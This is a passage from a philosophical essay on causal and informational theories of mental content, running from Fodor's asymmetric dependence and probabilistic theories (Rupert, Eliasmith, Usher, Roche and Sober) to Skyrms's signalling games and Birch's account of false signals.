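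Type 1 situations have another problem, which doesn't involve mistakes. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought means "dog", not "dog or question about Fido". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to separate the disjunction problem from the problem of false belief. The person has no false belief, yet we still need a reason to exclude the question from the thought's content. In Boghossian's example, the mistaken thought that platypuses aren't mammals leads someone to the correct thought that cows are.

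These cases show why it isn't enough to describe conditions that prevent error. Even in perfect light and with healthy eyes, a person thinking about horses may go on to think about cows with no cow nearby. Fodor came to see this as the basic flaw in every theory that relies on type 1 situations. Thoughts of cows have all sorts of causes but are still about cows, a feature of meaning he called robustness. For a simple detector that fires only at what is in front of the animal, explaining error and explaining robustness are largely the same problem, but a theory of thought has to do both.

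### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He accepts that a symbol has many causes and looks at how the causal connections depend on one another, without relying on a special situation.

A fox in poor light makes somebody think "dog" only because the person takes it for a dog. Foxes wouldn't trigger the thought if dogs didn't, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped doing so, perhaps because the person had learned to tell the two apart. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs, and not the other way round, so the thought is about dogs. For the same reason, the thought isn't about the question about Fido, which makes people think "dog" only because dogs do.

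Cohen sets out the 1990 version, on which a mental symbol S has the property p as its content if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that things with p cause S.
2. Things with p have actually caused some occurrences of S.
3. If things with any other property q cause S, that connection depends asymmetrically on the connection between p and S. It would fail if things with p did not cause S, but things with p would still cause S if it failed.

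The laws hold only when other things are equal, so a dog that nobody notices in a dark room is not a counterexample.

On this theory, the frog's cell means "fly" if pellets trigger it only because flies do, and not the reverse. That requires two statements to be true:

- If flies didn't trigger the cell, pellets wouldn't.
- If pellets didn't trigger the cell, flies still would.

Both statements sound plausible. Cummins examined a similar pair about mice and shrews by working out how each connection might break, and the same method can be applied to the frog. Flies and pellets both trigger the cell by casting a small dark image on the retina, so either connection could break if the object stopped casting the image or the image stopped triggering the cell.

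| Change | Do flies trigger the cell? | Do pellets trigger it? | Does a small dark image trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark images lose their effect on the cell | No | No | No |
| Pellets turn pale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flies turn pale | No | Yes | Yes |

The statement about flies is true if flies stop triggering the cell because the image has lost its effect, but false if they stop because they have turned pale. The statement about pellets is true if pellets turn pale, but false if the image has lost its effect. Both statements are true only if we break the connection with flies inside the frog and the connection with pellets outside it. If we break both in the same place, we find no difference between flies and pellets.

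A defender can say that some of these changes are less drastic than others. For someone who confuses shrews with mice, learning to recognise shrews is a small change that leaves the ability to recognise mice intact, while losing the response to anything that looks like a mouse would be a much larger one. Cummins doubts that this defence always works, because learning about shrews might just make people unsure about both animals, much as doctors who understand the difference between two diseases may still confuse them. He admits that he has no decisive argument against evaluating the two conditionals by different rules, but he finds it hard to believe that such a contrived pair explains why a symbol means "mouse". The defence looks weaker still for the frog, since turning flies pale is no more drastic than turning pellets pale.

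### What grounds the asymmetry

We assume the content that the dependence was supposed to explain if we say that the cell's response to pellets depends on its response to flies because the cell is there to detect flies and the frog mistakes pellets for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same objection for the thought of a dog, which in the brain is presumably some neurochemical event. If foxes can produce that event only because dogs can, the natural explanation is that the event means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs. Cummins likewise thinks that Fodor has the explanation backwards. On his view, when a shrew triggers the symbol for mice, this is an error because the symbol means "mouse", and the symbol might mean "mouse" even if its connections with mice and with shrews each depended on the other.

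According to Cohen, Fodor sometimes suggests that the dependencies are basic and need no further analysis. Fodor also claimed only that the theory's conditions would be enough for a state to have content, not that actual mental states get their content that way.

He made a similar argument about things like protons, which can trigger a thought only through a lot of inference. He argued that the theory needs a reliable connection between protons and the thought, however the mind produces it. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the heat fluid of an abandoned theory, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. That definition picks something out without explaining what it is.

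These replies make the theory harder to refute, but also less useful for finding out what a particular neuron represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts an example from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. A well-placed microelectrode can trigger almost any brain event, whether or not dogs or flies can trigger it too. The electrode's connection with the event therefore doesn't depend on any other cause's connection with it, and the third condition fails. Fodor's conditions may be sufficient for content, but if nearly every brain state can be triggered this way, hardly any meet them.

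Fodor required the dependence to hold at a single time, so on his account the frog's evolutionary history cannot supply the missing asymmetry. Frogs plausibly have such cells because flies fed their ancestors, so in a sense pellets trigger the cell only because flies once did. Fodor excluded this kind of dependence because a bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivation is not a thought about food. The requirement also gives him an answer to the case of the child who learned from pictures. Although aardvarks came to trigger the child's thought only because pictures did, Fodor holds that pictures now trigger it only because aardvarks do.

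Cummins describes a case in which the dependence runs both ways. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice have become so rare that the children practise by catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one, but she knows that only mice work in the potion. Shrews trigger her internal symbol only because the children are training to catch mice, and mice would trigger it only because she has practised on shrews. Cummins concludes that Fodor's theory gives the symbol the content "shrew or mouse", when it means "mouse".

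Fodor again replies that only her current dispositions count, and that the connection with mice is primary among them. Cummins finds this ad hoc. It is also hard to see which of her dispositions Fodor could mean, since she responds to both animals in the same way.

Boghossian generalises the difficulty by imagining a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in gravitational fields too strong for humans to survive. Any change that stopped either substance from triggering the thought "water" would also stop the other, so neither connection is more basic. Yet "water" refers to H₂O and not to ABC, which is a different substance.

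Fodor added the second condition to exclude such cases, since ABC that exists only on Pluto has never caused anyone's thoughts. Boghossian replies by imagining traces of ABC in our own lakes that sometimes cause people to think "water". This ABC ought to count as an impurity, but Fodor's theory can no longer exclude it. The second condition also creates a problem for thoughts of unicorns, since no unicorn has ever caused a thought. Such thoughts would have to be built out of simpler ones, and Boghossian sees no independent reason to believe that they are.

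### The image on the retina

In the frog's case, Fodor's conditions favour "small dark image on the retina" over "fly". As the last column of the table shows, a small dark image still triggers the cell when flies or pellets turn pale. When the image loses its effect, flies and pellets lose theirs too. Their connections with the cell therefore depend on the image's connection with it, and not the reverse.

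Fodor answered this objection for the case of human thought. A person can come to think a cow is nearby because of a glimpse, a smell, a sound or a long chain of reasoning. Almost any stimulus can prompt this thought in somebody with suitable background beliefs. There is no fixed list of stimuli on which all the other connections depend, and Fodor denied that an open-ended list could be the content of a simple concept.

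The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this may leave the theory with no answer instead of the right one. If one way that dogs look stopped triggering the thought, dogs could still trigger it by how they sound. If dogs stopped looking and sounding as they do, those sights and sounds would still trigger the thought, but dogs would not. No connection is then basic, so the theory assigns no content. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, also dispute Fodor's reasons for excluding such stimuli.

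Fodor's reply doesn't help with a cell that responds to a narrow range of images and has no background beliefs to widen that range, even if it works for people. On Fodor's theory, the cell's firing would be correct whenever a small dark image crossed the retina, whether the image came from a fly or a scrap of meat.

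## Theories that choose the best-correlated cause

Several later theories keep Dretske's idea that probabilities fix content but drop the requirement of certainty, which few real neurons could meet and which left no room for misrepresentation. On these theories, a state represents whichever candidate has the strongest statistical connection to it, however weak that connection is.

Two probabilities measure the connection between a thing and a state. The forward probability is the probability of the state given the thing, such as the 0.9 probability that the invented frog cell fires when a fly is present. The backward probability is the probability of the thing given the state, such as the 0.59 probability that a fly is present when the cell fires. Only the backward probability depends on how common flies are.

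### Rupert's success rates

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, measures correlation from cause to term. The theory covers mental terms for natural kinds, meaning the kinds that successful sciences study, but only simple terms whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions. Such a term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Rupert measures efficiency by dividing the number of times that members of a kind have caused the term by the number of times they have caused any mental term, so a horse that nobody notices doesn't affect the result. If horses have caused a mental term on 100 occasions, and this particular term on 45 of them, their success rate for it is 0.45.

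A kind can have a high success rate for a term even if it rarely causes the term. Perhaps only 5% of a person's thoughts of horses come from meeting a horse, and the rest from conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse causes a thought, it is nearly always a thought of a horse, so Rupert puts the success rate of horses above 99%. A cow on a dark night may make somebody think "horse", but cows usually cause other thoughts, so their success rate for "horse" is very low. The term therefore refers to horses, and the thought that the cow caused is a mistake.

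The highest success rate can also be low. A person's heart contributes to every thought the person has, so hearts have a tiny success rate for any given term. The term "heart" can still refer to hearts, as long as no other kind has a higher success rate for it.

### Eliasmith and Usher

*How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith 2000) applies a similar idea to neurons and groups of neurons, and Eliasmith defended it again in papers from 2005. On this theory, a neuron's content depends on the set of causes that has the highest statistical dependence with its responses across all stimulus conditions, measured by pointwise mutual information. A separate rule determines what the neuron is responding to at a given moment, namely the cause with the highest dependence under the conditions at that moment. A neuron misrepresents when the two rules give different results.

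Eliasmith's example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system whose firing depends most closely on horizontal velocity. If an experimenter flashes several stimuli in quick succession, the fly gets an illusion of movement and H1 fires. The flashes cause this firing, but it still means, falsely, that something is moving at a certain velocity.

Marius Usher's theory of 2001 compares probabilities in both directions. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state it as two inequalities. A state R represents a thing S if and only if:

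1. P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other thing S′
2. P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′

Both inequalities come from pointwise mutual information, which can be written as log₂ [P(R | S)/P(R)] or as log₂ [P(S | R)/P(S)]. When we compare several things that one state might represent, P(R) is the same for each and cancels, which leaves the first inequality. When we compare several states that might represent one thing, P(S) cancels instead, which leaves the second.

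The first inequality excludes anything that isn't the state's most reliable trigger. If dogs, wolves and fat cats all sometimes trigger a state, but dogs trigger it most reliably, the state can represent dogs but not wolves or cats. The second inequality excludes a state if the thing is more probable given another state. An animal may also have a state that responds to mammals in general, and dogs may even be its most reliable trigger. But a dog is more probable given the dog state than given the mammal state, so the mammal state doesn't represent dogs.

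In a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, Rosa Cao objects that Usher offered two separate schemes for two types of content, not a single joint test. Sebastián and Artiga accept in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that Usher can be read that way, but think the joint version captures the idea better. The choice between these readings matters little for the problems below that arise from the first inequality alone.

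### How these theories allow for error

The original frog cell fires at 90% of flies and 90% of pellets. Neither has the higher forward probability, so Usher's theory assigns the cell no content. Suppose instead that the cell fires at only 85% of pellets. "Fly" then has a higher forward probability than "pellet". It also has a higher one than "fly or pellet", whose forward probability is the average of 90% and 85%, weighted by how common flies and pellets are, or 88.3%. An average can't be higher than the highest figure in it, so a disjunction never has a higher forward probability than its best member. If no other cell is a better sign of flies, this one means "fly", and 40% of its firings are false.

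Errors can even outnumber correct responses. Eliasmith considers a bird that treats many harmless things as cats, which makes sense if missing a cat is fatal. Suppose that cats make up 5% of what the bird meets, and that 90% of cats and 30% of everything else trigger its cat state. About 86% of the state's occurrences are then false alarms. But the state still makes a cat 2.7 times as probable as before, and makes the absence of a cat slightly less probable. Eliasmith proves that the state raises the probability of a cat whenever cats trigger it more reliably than other things do, however rare cats are.

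The fact about averages also causes trouble by favouring contents that are too narrow. A visual state that responds to squares responds more reliably to squares in good light than to squares in general, so by the first inequality it should represent squares in good light. Dan Ryder, the other commentator on Sebastián and Artiga, notes that these theories avoid such results by restricting the candidate contents. Rupert allows only natural kinds, and Usher allows only objects, which excludes "a glimpse of a dog in the dark". Eliasmith rules out contents that mention a stimulus condition, since the comparison has to cover all conditions.

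Ryder considers such restrictions ad hoc. People have concepts of unnatural categories such as furniture, and nothing in the probabilities explains why a brain should represent squares rather than squares in good light. The objection seems right to me as a point about explanation, though a defender could reply that every theory of content has to start from some list of candidates.

### Bees and droneflies

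The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, and predators tend to leave it alone. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a predator with an internal state that makes it avoid an insect. Bees and droneflies each trigger this state with probability 0.6, and of every 100 such insects, 40 are bees and 60 are droneflies. Bees trigger the state 24 times and droneflies 36 times, so droneflies cause 60% of its occurrences.

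Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state nevertheless means "bee", or something close to it such as "dangerous animal". If it meant "dronefly", it would be a mystery why a predator in that state turns down a harmless meal. Yet Usher's first inequality fails for bees, because 0.6 is not greater than 0.6. As droneflies spread, predators may also find it worth attacking anything that looks like a bee, and bees may then evolve to look different. If droneflies came to trigger the state more reliably than bees do, the theory would then imply that it means "dronefly".

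The first inequality fails because bees and droneflies are equally likely to trigger the state, and it would fail in the same way if 99% of the insects were bees. So Artiga and Sebastián are wrong to blame this failure on the theory's dependence on how common things are, which would mean that killing some bees could change what an animal's state means. If droneflies triggered the state with probability 0.59, bees would satisfy the inequality, although almost 60% of the state's occurrences would still be false. The theory can therefore allow for frequent error, but not for a mimic that is as likely to trigger the state as the original.

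One response is to accept that the state represents whatever triggers it best, and Artiga and Sebastián think that Rupert at one point seems to suggest this. Rupert's own discussion, of an example from Peter Godfrey-Smith, is more guarded. In the example, mating with the wrong kind of male does serious harm to females of some species, but a female can safely miss nine out of ten suitable males if there are plenty of them. Rupert replies that a success rate of 0.1 is enough for representation if no other kind has a higher rate.

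Rupert then makes the case harder by adding males of a third species, which trigger the female's state more efficiently than males of her own species but do her almost no harm. The theory now implies that the state refers to the third species, which looks wrong. Rupert says that the right answer isn't clear, because the females still produce offspring, and asks for an argument that the state must refer to their own species. He also doubts that animals with automatic responses are a good guide to human thought. The predator's behaviour seems to provide the kind of argument Rupert asks for, since avoiding the insect makes sense only if the state has something to do with danger.

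Eliasmith could answer differently, by extending what he says about a person who can't tell cats from dogs and calls them all dogs. This person's state covers both animals, and applying it to a cat is an error only by the standards of people who can tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, the predator's state covers both bees and droneflies, and the predator makes no mistake by its own standards. This answer is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary explanation of mimicry, which is that the dronefly survives because it fools the predator.

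The state might instead represent the look that bees and droneflies share. Artiga and Sebastián grant that a simple predator's state could plausibly mean "bee-looking thing". But people can think about bees, not just about things that look like bees, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies.

### States that share a content

Only one candidate can satisfy each of Usher's inequalities, and Artiga and Sebastián object to this restriction in both cases. For example, two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still have the same effect on the eye's three types of cone cell. A state in the visual cortex that responds to both surfaces intuitively represents either one. But if one surface triggers the state slightly more often, the first inequality implies that the state doesn't represent the other.

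The second inequality prevents two states from representing the same thing. Psychologists have proposed that infants follow an object behind a screen better when sight and sound give the same information about its path. This suggests that a state in the visual cortex and a state in the auditory cortex both represent the path. On Usher's theory, only the state that makes the path more probable can represent it.

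Rupert suggested an amendment that lets a term refer to several kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above all the others. For the predator, this gives the content "bee or dronefly", so the disjunction problem returns. Artiga and Sebastián point out that success rates alone can't distinguish a state with two meanings from a state with one meaning and a regular mistake. Brian Skyrms avoids choosing among causes by including in a signal's content every state of the world whose probability the signal changes.

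The remaining objection is that these theories don't explain what makes a state a representation, since almost everything carries information. This is a gap but perhaps not a failure, since Sebastián and Artiga themselves doubt that the theories were meant to explain this.

### The distality problem

A chain of causes leads to every neural firing. The distality problem is to explain why the firing represents one cause in that chain, usually an object, and not a nearer or more distant one. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate it with the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers usually take to represent faces. Suppose that a network there fires more reliably at faces than at any other object. Signals from the eye reach it through the thalamus, and its firing will normally correlate even more closely with activity in the thalamus. A theory that chooses the best-correlated cause then implies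 that the network represents activity in the thalamus. Even if we exclude brain states, "face-looking thing" remains a strong alternative to "face" as what the network represents.

Eliasmith anticipated a version of this objection. When somebody looks at a dog, why does the resulting state represent the dog and not the light it reflects into the eye? No single photon is a good candidate for what the state represents, because the retina absorbs it while the neurons continue firing. The whole collection of photons that bounce off the dog and reach the eye is a better candidate.

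Eliasmith prefers the dog because it is much simpler to specify than the collection. The dog is also the common source of what we see, hear and smell. And people draw conclusions from the state that make sense for dogs but not for photons, such as that the thing is vicious. These reasons are sensible, but none of them shows that the dog has the highest statistical dependence with the state.

To exclude earlier brain activity, Eliasmith adds that a state can't refer to anything that falls under the description of the system's own computations. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, so the rule assumes part of what it should explain. The rule also fails to exclude photons and wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body.

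Cao's reply draws on vision science. The same object produces very different patterns of activity early in the visual system depending on light, angle and distance, but some states in higher visual areas respond to it in all these conditions. Such a state may therefore correlate more strongly with the object than with any one early pattern.

This helps if we compare backward probabilities, because each pattern is rare even when the higher state occurs. It doesn't help with forward probabilities. If the object affects the higher state only through these patterns, the probability of the state given the object is an average of its probabilities given each pattern, so at least one pattern makes the state at least as probable as the object does.

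Ryder makes a related point about a state that represents red moving objects and depends on two earlier states, one for redness and one for motion. The motion state alone predicts the later state poorly, because many moving things aren't red. But the two earlier states together predict it better than the red moving object does, because there are fewer chances for error between them and the later state.

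### Testing the formulas

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, give proofs instead of such examples. They examine what they call purely probabilistic causal theories, which assign content to a state using only a list of its possible causes and the probabilities that connect those causes with the state. Let R be the occurrence of the state and X its correct content.

In the disjunction test, a theory has to choose X over another cause Y and over "X or Y". X and Y never occur together, but each sometimes occurs with R. In the distality test, a distant cause D leads to X, X leads to a nearer cause N, and N leads to R. The theory has to choose X over D and N. Each cause raises the probability of everything later in the chain, and each intermediate link screens off what comes before it from what comes after. For example, given whether N occurs, X makes no difference to the probability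 of R.

Both tests are easy to pass. A theory passes a test if it gives the right answer for even one set of probabilities, realistic or not, and it can use a different set for each test. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a theory, but failing counts heavily against it.

| R represents X if and only if | Passes disjunction test? | Passes distality test? |
|---|---|---|
| P(X \| R) = 1 | No | No |
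| P(R \| X) = 1 | Yes | No |
| P(X \| R) > P(X) | Yes | No |
| P(R \| X) > P(R) | Yes | No |
| P(X \| R) is higher than for any rival | No | Yes |
| P(R \| X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |
| P(X \| R) − P(X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |
| P(R \| X) − P(R) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |

None of the eight formulas passes both tests. The first is similar to Dretske's definition but simpler, and the one that chooses the highest P(R | X) is close to the theories of Rupert, Usher and Eliasmith. Roche and Sober count the two formulas about raised probability as one theory, because R raises the probability of X exactly when X raises the probability of R. They could also have merged the last formula with the one that chooses the highest P(R | X). The two always give the same result, because subtracting the same P(R) from every candidate's score doesn't change which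 is highest.

The only formula that passes the distality test chooses the cause with the highest backward probability, which is the probability of the cause given R. In Roche and Sober's example, this probability is 0.676 for X, 0.637 for D and 0.632 for N. X is more probable than N because N never occurs without X, while X sometimes occurs without N. But the formula has to fail the disjunction test, because "X or Y" is always more probable given R than X alone.

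Roche and Sober construct 240 hybrids of these formulas, and none passes both tests. Half require a content to satisfy all of two or more formulas, and half require it to satisfy at least one of them. If X must have both the highest backward and the highest forward probability, it fails the first requirement whenever "X or Y" is a rival and the second whenever N is. If meeting either requirement is enough, X may qualify, but so do "X or Y" and N. Some of the 240 are duplicates, given the extra equivalence, but this doesn't affect the result.

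### Why the nearer cause wins

The proof for forward probabilities depends on screening off. Since X affects R only through N, the probability of R given X is an average:

P(R | X) = P(N | X) × P(R | N) + P(not N | X) × P(R | not N)

R is more probable with N than without it. The average must therefore be lower than P(R | N), unless X makes N certain, in which case the two are equal.

Suppose that 90% of passing flies cast a small dark image on a frog's retina, and that a cell fires at 95% of such images and 5% of the time without one. The probability of firing is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86, given a fly, and 0.95 given the image. No choice of numbers can reverse the order. Roche and Sober note that Usher's theory therefore fails even when it requires both inequalities, because a distant cause such as the fly can never satisfy the first when a nearer cause such as the image is a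 rival.

A longer argument of the same kind shows that R always raises the probability of N more than that of X. The formulas that require only a raised probability fail to single out one cause, because all three causes in the chain meet that requirement.

### Correlation, mutual information and a squared measure

When Fodor argued that a state correlates better with "S or T" than with S, he was using "correlation" to mean the backward probability. Roche and Sober point out that statisticians use the word differently. Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, takes base rates into account, and adding a second cause can lower it. In one of their examples, the state's correlation is 0.51 with X and −0.51 with "X or Y".

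A theory that chooses the cause with the highest correlation coefficient can pass the disjunction test, but not in every case. For the original frog cell, the coefficient is 0.65 for "fly" and 0.85 for "fly or pellet", so the theory chooses "fly or pellet". The theory fails the distality test because R always correlates more strongly with the proximal cause N than with the distal cause X.

Roche and Sober also try a theory based on mutual information. It first compares ways of dividing up the possibilities, such as X and not X, or N and not N, and chooses the division that has the most mutual information with whether R occurs. It then chooses the member of that division with the highest pointwise mutual information with R. This theory also passes the disjunction test, but the data processing inequality guarantees that X and not X never carry more information about R than N and not N do.

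Roche and Sober found one formula that passes both tests. By this formula, the content is the candidate with the highest value of P(X | R)² − P(X)². In their distality example, this gives 0.393 for X, 0.377 for N and 0.277 for D. Without the squares, N would score higher than X, at 0.481 to 0.424. Squaring gives more weight to a high final probability, which favours X in this example. Roche and Sober call the measure strange-looking and ask why one should square the probabilities instead of cubing them.

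The formula also fails a stricter version of the disjunction test. Most of the formulas pass the original test with an example in which Y makes R less probable, even though Y is supposed to trigger R. The stricter test requires both X and Y to raise the probability of R, as flies and pellets do for the frog's cell. Under that requirement, the squared measure always gives "X or Y" a higher score than X. So does plain subtraction. The frog cell's firing raises the probability of a fly by 0.39 and of a pellet by 0.195, so it raises the probability of "fly or pellet" by 0.585. With the stricter test in place, none of the formulas that Roche and Sober examine passes both tests.

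Roche and Sober leave open whether probabilities alone can fix content. They built the many formulas they tested from a small set of tools, and they think other tools are worth trying. They compare the project to adaptationism, the research programme in biology that explains organisms' traits by natural selection, and say that failure so far to solve a particular problem is no reason to dismiss either one. Artiga and Sebastián are less hopeful and suggest adding function. They also warn that if a state's function can pick out the face when its statistics favour something nearer, it is no longer clear what the statistics contribute.

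## Content in simple signalling games

The formulas that Roche and Sober tested cover only what causes a state. A signalling game also includes what happens after a signal is sent. Someone acts on it, and the results affect whether the signal stays in use. David Lewis introduced these games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals can acquire meaning by convention. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later adapted them to organisms that need not be capable of rational choice, such as monkeys and bacteria. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender–Receiver Coordination* (2020) describes Lewis's game as a "minimal model" of communication in general.

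### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

The game has a sender, who observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. The sender follows a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver follows a rule for which act to choose after each signal. Either rule can involve chance.

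Lewis assumed that rational agents choose these rules. In Skyrms's version, rules that bring higher payoffs become more common through natural selection or learning. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) describes a simple learning process that uses urns. There are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and the players succeed only if the act matches the state. The sender has an urn for each state, holding a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn to decide what to do. After a success, each returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. Mathematicians have proved that this process leads to perfect signalling with probability 1, though chance determines which signal ends up with which state.

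The players have then reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own rule. It is also a separating equilibrium, because the sender has a different signal for each state. The game also has worse equilibria, called pooling equilibria, in which the sender sends the same signal in both states and the receiver ignores it. Neither gains by changing alone. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao note in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017) that evolving populations often end up in a pooling equilibrium when one state is much more probable than the other, because always doing what suits the more probable state already works well.

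In the frog's case, the sender might be the cell that fires in response to flies, and the receiver might be whatever controls the frog's snapping. In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) thinks these roles correspond at least roughly to perception and action in a simple cognitive system, but says it isn't clear whether neurons in brains like ours fit the model.

### Content as a list of changes

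Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* defines the informational content of a signal M as a list, or vector, of its pointwise mutual information with each state:

⟨log₂ [P(S₁ | M) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂ | M) / P(S₂)], …⟩

Suppose a monkey's surroundings have four equally likely states: an eagle is near, a leopard is near, a snake is near, or no predator is near. If the monkey gives a certain call only when a leopard is near, the call raises the probability of a leopard from 1/4 to 1. This is a fourfold increase, so the leopard entry in the call's content is log₂ 4 = 2. The call lowers the other three probabilities to 0, and Skyrms writes the logarithm of 0 as −∞. The content of the call, with the states in the order above, is therefore ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩.

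When a signal excludes at least one state in this way, Skyrms says it also has propositional content, the kind that a sentence can express. This content is the disjunction of the states that the signal doesn't exclude, which for the call is just "leopard". The firing of the original frog cell has the content ⟨1.56, 1.56, −2.61⟩ for fly, pellet and neither, so it excludes none of these states and has no propositional content.

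Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how the probabilities have changed. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain changes nothing if the chance is normally 50%, but it still seems to have content as long as other forecasts were possible. He suggests listing the probability of each state given the signal instead. The leopard call then has the content ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩ and the frog cell's firing has ⟨0.590, 0.295, 0.115⟩. Shea and colleagues adopt this version but add that a signal has no informational content if it leaves every probability unchanged.

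### Isaac's semantics for natural meaning

Isaac argues that Skyrms's vector is a full semantics for natural meaning. Isaac requires a semantics to assign each sign a unique object that captures everything the sign conveys and that we can compare with the world. The vector also allows meanings to be more or less similar. For example, dark clouds and low pressure both make rain more probable, so their vectors are close together.

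These vectors also differ from the meanings of sentences in other ways. We can't calculate the vector for two events together from their separate vectors, and the vector for an event's absence isn't the opposite of the vector for the event. Learning that a die came up two raises the probability of an even number from 1/2 to 1, but learning that it didn't come up two only lowers that probability from 1/2 to 2/5.

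Isaac's evidence comes from a 2007 study by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who counted how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. They built a vector for each word from these counts and tested whether words with similar meanings had similar vectors. One test used synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Of the many kinds of vector they tried, the best listed each word's pointwise mutual information with other words, with every negative value replaced by zero. The same vector with the negative values left in performed worst.

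Isaac blames the poor result on limited data, since two words may fail to occur together just because the text is too short. On a smaller body of text, the version without negative values outperformed the others by an even wider margin. Isaac also notes that vectors of plain conditional probabilities, which resemble Godfrey-Smith's alternative, performed worse.

This is weaker support for the theory than Isaac suggests. The successful version discards the negative values, including those that exclude a state, which give a signal its propositional content on Skyrms's account. The vectors also relate words only to other words, and Isaac accepts that these relations aren't the words' full conventional meaning. Two words can have similar vectors even if nothing in the vectors shows what either word is about.

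Isaac's theory counts a signal as an error only if its content depends on probabilities that no longer hold, so an ordinary false alarm isn't an error. Suppose the frog moves from its pond to a tank where the probabilities of fly, pellet and neither are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its cell now fires 73% of the time, and a fly is only 1.23 times more probable when the cell fires than it is overall, compared with 2.95 times in the pond. If the pond's probabilities fixed the content, the firing now misrepresents how strongly it is connected with flies.

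But this is a different kind of error from the one we wanted to explain. Every firing in the tank is wrong, even at flies, and no firing in the pond is wrong, even at pellets. The proposal also needs a reason why the pond's statistics should fix the content, much as Dretske needed a reason to privilege the learning period. Isaac leaves a full analysis to future work.

### Why Skyrms's content is never false

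Vervet monkeys occasionally give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that Skyrms's account can't treat this, or anything else, as a false signal. For a signal to be false on some occasion, two things must be true:

- Its content excludes some state, so the probability of that state given the signal is 0.
- Somebody has sent the signal while that state held.

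Skyrms treats probabilities as frequencies, so the first condition means that nobody ever sends the signal in that state, and the second means that somebody has. Once a vervet has given the call in response to a cheetah, the call no longer excludes cheetahs, and its content becomes "leopard or cheetah". Lowering the required certainty would allow for error, but Birch rejects this because he wants to keep Dretske's principles about conjunctions and chains of signals.

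For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it makes the actual state less probable or some other state more probable. He calls it deception when a sender systematically benefits from misinformation to the receiver's detriment. One of his examples has three equally likely states. In the third, sender and receiver agree on the best act. In the first two, the receiver's best act depends on the state, and it gives the receiver 10 and the sender 2. A compromise act gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in either state. The sender therefore uses one signal for both states, and the receiver responds with the compromise act. Skyrms calls this signal a "half-truth", because in the first state it raises the probability of the second.

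Godfrey-Smith replies that the sender is only withholding information, because the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true. In a real case of deception, such as a vervet that gives a false alarm to keep a rival away, some uses of the signal help to maintain the signalling system and others exploit it. If the exploitative uses became too common, receivers would stop responding. In Skyrms's example, all uses of the shared signal help to maintain it.

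### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch's remedy is to base a signal's propositional content on the information it *would* carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's current state. If the game has such equilibria but the population hasn't reached one, the nearest is roughly the one that requires the least change in behaviour. If the game has none, the nearest is the one we could create with the smallest change to the game, for example to the cost of a signal.

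Birch applies this to the Philip Sidney game. The sender is either healthy or needy and can send a signal that lowers its own fitness. The donor, a relative, decides whether to give up some water, which helps a needy sender more than a healthy one. For some sizes of these fitness effects, the game has a hybrid equilibrium in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the donor sometimes gives water after a signal but never without one.

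The signal excludes neither state, so on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content. But for biologically plausible values, the nearest separating equilibrium is usually one in which only needy senders signal. On Birch's account, the signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and is false when a healthy sender uses it. Birch prefers this approach to one that explains false signals as malfunctions, because an animal that lies for its own benefit may be functioning properly.

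Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest separating equilibrium may be far from what anybody does. In their example, a sender with three signals sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, the sender uses signal 2 1% of the time and signal 3 the other 99%. The smallest change that produces a separating equilibrium is to reserve signal 2 for state 2. So Birch's account implies that signal 2 already means state 2, although the sender has only ever sent it in state 3. The result is the same if the percentages are 49 and 51.

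Birch himself gives another difficult case. Suppose there are 100 states and 99 signals. Of these signals, 98 each indicate a single state perfectly, and the remaining one covers the last two states. Adding a hundredth signal would make separation possible, but nothing determines which of the two states it would come to indicate. There is therefore no nearest separating equilibrium, and the account seems to deny content to all 99 signals. Birch agrees that this is too restrictive.

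### Functional content

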